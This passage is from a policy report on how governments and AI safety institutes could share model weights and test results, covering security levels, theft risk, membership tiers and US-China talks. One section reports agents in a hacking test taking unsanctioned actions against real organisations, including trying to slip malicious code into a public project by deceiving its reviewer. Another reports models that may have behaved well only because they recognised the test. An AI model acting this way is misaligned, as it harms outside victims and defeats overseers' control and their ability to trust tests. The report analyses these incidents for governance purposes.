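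Deleting a model promptly can also destroy evidence. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, three US agencies asked operators in October 2026 to preserve a model's weights and test environment after an incident, as far as an investigation requires. An institute that had promised to delete a model on a fixed date might have to choose between keeping that promise and preserving the evidence. The transfer agreement should postpone deletion if there is an incident and specify who guards the file in the meantime.

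### Weights that run only on named chips

With encryption, the sender can enforce these promises instead of only checking them. The sender gives the recipient an encrypted file and releases the key only to a secure enclave running the agreed program on a named chip. The recipient can copy the file, but no copy works without the key, so the sender doesn't need to search for backups. The program can also limit the number and kind of tests.

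Because the recipient has the chip, it might extract the key with a physical attack such as TEE.fail without the sender noticing. Hardware locks therefore protect better against a careless institute or a dishonest employee than against a government determined to keep the model.

Requiring the sender to approve every new program removes much of the reason for having the weights, because the recipient's researchers can't change the model freely. For many tests, the recipient gains little over remote access except the ability to keep its questions secret.

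### Theft from an honest institute

An institute that keeps all its promises can still have its copy stolen. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. It then defined five security levels based on which attackers each should stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
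| 2 | Professional hackers looking for opportunities |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |

The experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers can do, but much less about what states can do. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes level 5 attackers as having expertise years ahead of anything public. An institute that holds an unreleased frontier model without its safeguards (case 2) should expect such attackers, because the institute's copy is as valuable as the developer's.

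Little public evidence shows which security level any organisation has reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker gives a personal estimate for developers, noting that their level is "not publicly stated anywhere". No institute in the Network appears to have published a rating either. Level 5 is very probably still out of reach, since IFP, a Washington think tank, has published a proposal for a rapid national effort to achieve it.

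The best evidence about evaluators' security comes from METR, a non-profit. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers stole a key to public models and used it to run up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. The incidents show that attackers are interested in evaluators, but two incidents at a non-profit are little evidence of how well a government institute protects itself.

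Attacks are getting cheaper. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a hardened imitation of a research company's network that it had spent five months preparing. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

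The models had some advantages. Nobody was defending the network, AISI had turned off some Windows protections, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The NCSC cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Still, an institute that can keep criminals out this year may not be able to once they have next year's models. It should therefore review its security for as long as it holds the weights, and the growing risk is another reason to hold them only briefly.

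The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Canada, the EU and the UK all belong to the Network, but the article doesn't link the attacks to their institutes.

### One holder and five

Suppose again that each holder has a 2% risk of theft each year (an invented figure). With *n* holders over *t* years, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98^(*nt*).

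| | Over one year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| Five holders | 9.6% | 39.7% |

The formula assumes independence, meaning that a theft from one holder doesn't change the chance of a theft from another. Institutes often use the same software, so a single flaw might expose all of them. That kind of link lowers the chance of at least one theft. If a theft from one always meant a theft from all five, the yearly chance would be 2%, the same as for one holder. Other links raise the chance, because a thief can use what they learn at one institute to steal from the next, and more people know where the model is.

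Holders also differ in how well they guard the weights. If four holders each have a 1% yearly risk of theft and a fifth has a 10% risk, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 13.5%. Removing the fifth holder lowers that to 3.9%, while halving the risk at the other four lowers it only to 11.8%. The institutes would therefore do better to keep the weights out of their weakest facility and let its staff test the model somewhere else.

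### Agents that acted outside the test

The model itself can also cause harm during a test. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a system that was running a hacking test. AISI had run the test 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, published in August, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the reviewer, who refused to accept it. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

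Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Nine of its 43 runs included at least one action, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. These figures aren't reliable rates, because some later agents built on what an earlier one had left online and most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to measure what the models could do. In some runs, a faulty task description had also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed within the rules. None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox, the environment that separated them from AISI's other systems. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and some of it went unnoticed for up to three days. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

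Developers had similar trouble in 2026. Anthropic found four incidents, all in hacking tests built by one outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Two of the organisations affected by the first three incidents hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. OpenAI reported a comparable mistake in a test with the security company Irregular. In the separate Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test that was isolated.

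Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to a single faulty scenario. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's report on protecting weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. A small institute trying such tests for the first time should not expect to avoid mistakes that specialists have made.

In the British tests, the weights probably stayed on the developers' servers. A host that runs the weights itself also risks an agent copying them out. The US agencies tell operators to pay particular attention to any channel that would allow this. An agent that went unnoticed for three days would have ample time for a 13-minute transfer, unless the host had limited the connection's speed.

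Agents can also learn about the host. In April 2026, AISI reported that an open-source agent in its sandbox had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. AISI had taken steps to prevent this. In a remote test, whatever an agent finds can end up on the developer's servers in another country.

A foreign host would also have to answer for another country's model. If an American model running in London attacked a company in Seoul, the attack would appear to come from the British government, and three governments would want the records. The host and the sender should agree beforehand who can stop the test and how quickly they must tell a victim. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one breach, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece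 by an executive at the security company Mitiga.

### New rules for test sites

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and changed how it designs them. It then resumed most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access, which agents used to get by default in hacking tests. AISI also checks that an agent can solve each task by the intended route. These changes address the causes AISI identified, but outsiders can't yet judge how well they work.

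Better-behaved models might also reduce the risk. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree on whether later models improved through training or because they recognised the test. If they recognised the test, their good behaviour in it would be poor evidence that they are safe elsewhere. AISI also found in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, so a host shouldn't relax its controls just because a model is new.

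*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices. Operators should let an agent reach only approved addresses, through a gateway they monitor, and should resume testing after an incident only when senior managers accept the risk. They should also assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", as quoted in The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies ask operators to report incidents to the American institute and the NSA. Britain plans its own system for reporting serious incidents and near-misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, so a joint test might have to satisfy both governments.

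The agencies define a control incident as a significant "uninstructed" action in which an agent breaks its operator's limits. They treat actions caused by a planted backdoor as instructed. If a misaligned research model attacked a real company because researchers had trained it to, the operator might conclude that it had no control incident to report. Institutes should report such an attack anyway, because the victim suffers the same harm either way.

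Host institutes should also record the exact configuration of every run, as SC Media recommends for commercial tests. If a host discovers months later that one of its test networks was open to the internet, it can identify which models used that network and tell the institutes that supplied them.

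## Which states should take part

A sender can't check what a foreign government does with a copy it can read, so it has to choose its recipients well. No single list of trusted states will suit every kind of sharing, because a government that can safely receive test results may not be safe to trust with a model. The table compares four groups of states and gives the most that the members of each could sensibly share. The groups are two close allies such as Britain and the United States, the ten members of the Network, all parties to a future treaty, and rivals such as the United States and China.

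| | Two close allies | The Network | Treaty parties | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased frontier model with safeguards (case 1) | Remote access, and weights if a test needs them | Remote access for members the developer accepts | Results after release | Results after release |
| Safeguards-removed model (case 2) | Logged remote access or a visit | Visits by vetted testers | Warnings | Urgent warnings |
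| Capability-raised model (case 3) | Tests scored on the holder's machines | Scores | Warnings | Urgent warnings |
| Misaligned research model on open weights (case 4) | The file | The file | The file | Published files |

### Two close allies

Britain and the United States have already tested models of the first two kinds. A second experienced team can catch the first one's mistakes, and remote access creates no extra copy that could be stolen. The weakness of this arrangement has been its dependence on permission. In 2026, a request from the White House was enough to interrupt British testing. The two countries solved a harder version of this problem in 1958 by agreeing to exchange nuclear weapon designs, which American law otherwise kept from every foreign government.

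British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs, but the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the collaboration. Talks on resuming it collapsed in 1950 after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team who had passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. A 1954 act let US officials tell allies about a weapon's size, weight and effects, but not how to build one. Britain meanwhile developed its own weapons and tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957.

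The legal route to the 1958 agreement had four steps:

1. Congress amended the act so that the government could share design information with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower signed the amendment on 2 July 1958. It named no country, but a congressional committee explained that theoretical knowledge and a few tests would not be enough, which left only Britain.
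2. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day.
3. The president had to find that the cooperation would help American defence and would not create an unreasonable risk.
4. Congress had 30 days to block the agreement. It did not, and the agreement took effect on 4 August.

Under Article II, each side shares weapon information when it decides, after consultation, that the other side needs the information to improve its own designs. Article V rules out handing over complete weapons. A 1959 amendment extended the agreement to nuclear materials and non-nuclear parts.

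Article VII limits what either side may pass on. Britain may give American information to a third state only if the United States has already given that state the same information, or if American law would let the United States share it directly and the United States agrees. So France could not get from Britain what Congress had refused it. This rule is more flexible than the Chemical Weapons Convention's flat ban on retransfer. It would suit joint tests better because an institute could bring in a third partner with the supplier's consent.

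The agreement is still in force, partly because Britain had its own tested designs to offer in return. Scientists from both countries also met in standing working groups on particular subjects, and Britain came to rely on American material and on the Nevada test site. The exchange was also designed to be slow to end. After the first ten years, either side could stop sharing information only at the end of a five-year term and with a year's notice. The part on materials had an expiry date, which the governments extended repeatedly and then removed in 2024.

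None of this obliged the United States to share any particular secret, so mutual dependence probably protected Britain more than the text did. Still, a year's notice compares well with the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which took effect the same day. An American law restricting hazardous models could include a similar exception for partner institutes, with enough notice to finish a test.

The "substantial progress" condition would not work well for AI. It limited the danger in 1958 because Britain already knew how to make a hydrogen bomb and had less to learn from American designs. With AI, China would meet the condition more easily than Britain, which trains far fewer leading models. In return, Britain's institute can offer skill at testing, including finding weaknesses that developers then fix. States should therefore choose partners for an AI agreement by the quality of their testing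 and security.

### What to share with the Network

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) gives the most direct advice on which states to include next. Thurnherr, of King's College London, argues that the two institutes benefit from sharing information with the Network in three ways. First, shared methods spare developers from conflicting demands and give them less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards. Second, openness builds trust. Third, more institutes can contribute to research if they don't have to repeat work already done.

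She weighs these benefits against two main risks. Developers may stop cooperating if an institute spreads their secrets, and every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. She then sorts each kind of information into one of three tiers, based on whether it includes a company's sensitive property and whether a leak could help somebody build a more capable model or threaten national security.

| Tier | Information | Main benefits | Main risks |
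|---|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Lessons from running an institute, standards for testing and managing risk, test software, definitions of an AI incident | Less duplicated work, more agreement on methods | Low |
| "Gray Area" | Early research, detailed test methods, forecasts, test results shared after a model's release | A fuller picture of the dangers, more institutes able to run tests | Misuse of methods that draw out dangerous abilities, friction with developers |
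| "High Trust" | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, weights and other company secrets, reports of cyberattacks on developers | Trust, early warning | Theft of models, loss of developers' cooperation |

Thurnherr recommends sharing the first tier by default and deciding case by case on the second. The two institutes should keep the third tier from the Network for now, though they might share some of it with a trusted ally. Results on an unreleased model move from the third tier to the second once the model is public.

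The framework puts an unreleased model (case 1) and a model with its safeguards removed (case 2) in the top tier. An open-weight model whose capabilities have been raised (case 3) contains no company secrets, but it also belongs there because of what a thief could do with it. Thurnherr doesn't discuss misaligned research models (case 4). But if one is no more capable than its public base model, it raises neither of her concerns, and the institutes should share it by default.

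She also warns that too much sharing could leave every institute using the same methods. The Network's first pilot supports this concern, because one shared program might have given all three teams the same low maths score. Members could share software for most of a test and still have one team write its own.

The framework assumes that Britain and the United States both have privileged access to developers. Thurnherr acknowledges that they could lose this access, and Britain partly lost it in 2026. A country that loses access has more reason to value the Network's other members, since it may need their results.

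### Tiers of membership

Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, proposed dividing the Network's members into tiers. They wrote the paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, just before the Network's founding meeting.

| Tier | Who would belong | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established safety institute or equivalent | Vote, lead working groups, use all shared resources |
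| Associate | Countries whose work on AI safety is just beginning, or that core members are reluctant to work with closely | Join working groups, use some resources, observe decisions |
| Observer | Other countries, international bodies, universities, companies | Advise on particular projects |

The case for wider membership is that no country is immune to AI-assisted cyberattacks or weapons, and that China and the United Arab Emirates develop advanced models outside the Network. New members would also bring money, staff and legitimacy. Several countries could share a regional institute instead of each having its own. However, some newcomers would have weaker cybersecurity or less expertise, and existing members may refuse to work with rivals.

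They suggest two compromises for China. The government could become an associate member, much as Britain invited Chinese officials to only some sessions of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. Or individual scientists or organisations could join as observers. Their candidates include a policy institute at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab, which built a safety benchmark with questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A third candidate, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is part of a government ministry. Short projects would suit such partners, because a failed collaboration would end with the project.

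Adan, Guest and Araujo agree with Thurnherr that the Network should not copy the British and American arrangements for access to unreleased models. Companies may not want to give access to a body that includes a regulator such as the EU AI Office, and the Network can't compel them. Some core members may also lack the security to hold sensitive information.

These are good reasons against giving every member access automatically, but they don't rule out access for some members. A developer can open an account for Japan's institute without opening one for Brussels. The institutes could also use secure enclaves, as Singapore's did in 2026. Kenya or Canada would gain the chance to run a test instead of only scoring one.

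The membership tiers work well for votes and working groups, but not for deciding who should hold a model. A country can qualify as a core member by founding a well-funded institute before it can keep out a foreign intelligence service. Alliances are no better as a criterion, since the withdrawn American list of allies left out Singapore, which has helped lead every joint exercise. Members should grant custody of weights separately from membership tier, after inspecting the facility.

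### Parties to a future treaty

A treaty would bring in states with no institute and little testing experience. They could report incidents in a common format, receive warnings, and use the same misaligned models to train their own testers. Those benefits would give small states a reason to join.

Sharing weights this widely would be reckless. If each of 20 holders independently had the invented 2% risk of theft each year, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about one in three. A state could also leave an AI treaty and would still have any model files it had received. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

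A treaty that covered most advanced models would include both the United States and China. It should therefore permit transfers between members without requiring them, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

Common standards are a more realistic start. LBC reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has offered to act as an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles on frontier AI and wants to make the subject the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency. President Trump has said he will resist attempts to rein in the technology. States may find it easier to agree on how to test a model than on which models to restrict.

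### Areas where rivals could cooperate

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine the dangers of working with a rival. They ask whether cooperation would:

- advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere
- help the rival catch up or pull ahead
- expose other national secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid
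- give the rival an opening to cause harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software.

They apply these criteria to four areas of research. The table condenses their discussion.

| Area | Main dangers | Ways to limit them |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about a model or data centre | Inspectors learn about chips and security, or a rival plants a backdoor in the checking tools | Check only agreed facts, and develop the tools in public |
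| Protocols: shared standards and good practice | A state steers the standards to suit its own companies | Write down what all sides already know |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | A rival uses them to build more capable models or tampers with them | Share general test software |
| Evaluations: testing models | Test methods improve a rival's models, cyber tests expose secrets, or joint tests give access to the models | Test for bias or false statements |

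Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but they do not rank the areas within each pair. They assessed only the risks of each kind of cooperation, not the benefits. They also say that rivals should not avoid the harder areas altogether.

Two historical examples show how rivals can limit what they reveal. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Under the Open Skies Treaty, states let one another fly over their territory with certified cameras and sensors of an agreed resolution. The observed state may inspect the aircraft before the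 flight.

A standard for protecting model weights resembles the first example. The United States and China both lose if a criminal group steals a model that can design pathogens, and they could agree on how to store such a model without revealing how either protects its own. Each might still hold back, because better security in the other country would also keep out its own spies. But a shared standard would be more useful than a joint test of bias, which carries little risk but would not show whether a model could help make weapons.

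### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have mostly kept to safer subjects. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The first session took place in September during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

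The leaders confirmed the dialogue at a White House summit later that month and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe the purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits and do not mention testing. The next exchange is due "by November" according to the American statement and "in November" according to the Chinese one.

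Bessent then suggested subjects for the talks, including agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for incident alerts but no technological cooperation. One of them, the consultant Paul Triolo, pointed out that each government would first need to make its own companies report incidents. He suggested existing safety institutes could staff the channel.

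Testing became part of the American agenda on 10 November, when Bessent said in a speech in New York that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not propose joint tests or access to each other's models. If the exchange stayed general, it could count as cooperation on protocols, which is the easier kind for rivals. Sharing detailed techniques for drawing out dangerous abilities would be much more sensitive.

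Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent afterwards described an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no agreement on testing, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that even the military understanding appeared in no written statement. Bessent also called American technological leadership the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

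The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's United Daily News. Neither government appears to have published an account of it, so it is unclear whether the session took place or included any discussion of testing. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What a test teaches

Whoever receives a test for dangerous abilities can learn from it what to build. Bucknall and colleagues note that a numerical test gives a developer a target, and that methods for getting the best performance out of a model can also be used to improve the model itself. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" began as a way of prompting models and is now built into some of them. Thurnherr adds that leaked results could draw a hostile group towards research it hadn't thought promising.

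A government can learn far more from a set of test questions than from a single score. Suppose it wants a model that helps with nerve agents and receives 500 scored questions on them. It can train many versions, compare them on the questions as often as it likes, and keep the best. If two versions each answer about half of the questions correctly, a gap of about six percentage points between them is unlikely to arise by chance. If the government learned only that an American model had scored 70%, it would know that such a model was possible, but not how to make one.

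Even yes-or-no answers can help a capable state. In 1989 the American political scientist Richard Ullman revealed that US officials had secretly helped France's nuclear weapons programme from the 1970s through what they called "negative guidance". French scientists described what they planned to do, and the Americans told them whether their approach was right. The United States intended to help an ally, but a rival could learn in a similar way from a test if it could repeat the test freely.

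One argument for including rivals is that excluding them may not stop them from developing the technology. The 1958 agreement left out France and China, but France tested its first nuclear bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. Chinese companies already build advanced AI models and publish the weights of many of them. If the Chinese government takes no part in joint testing, it may miss dangers that foreign testers know how to find, and the models will still be available worldwide. Chinese organisations run their own safety tests, but foreign governments have little way of checking the results.

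China may distrust American evaluations too. The American institute judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be further behind American models than DeepSeek's own results suggested, partly because of an unpublished programming test that DeepSeek could not examine. A Chinese official could dismiss that result as propaganda, and would have the same excuse to dismiss a later American warning that a Chinese model could help someone cause a pandemic.

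The American institute could easily settle the programming dispute by retiring some of its questions, giving them to DeepSeek with the transcripts, and writing new ones. It can't do this with questions about pathogens, where the danger of teaching a rival outweighs the benefit of letting it check the result. The United States can still test published Chinese models itself and warn Beijing privately about a serious danger, with enough evidence for Chinese experts to reproduce the problem safely.

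China has no comparable way to check closed American models. An arrangement like the Open Skies Treaty could give it a limited one. Both governments would agree on a test program, inspect it, and run it in an enclave on the developer's premises. The program would report only whether the model had crossed an agreed danger threshold, and each side could test a given model only once, after its release. A single result about a finished model would be of little use to a rival in training its own models, as long as the rival couldn't submit those models for scoring.
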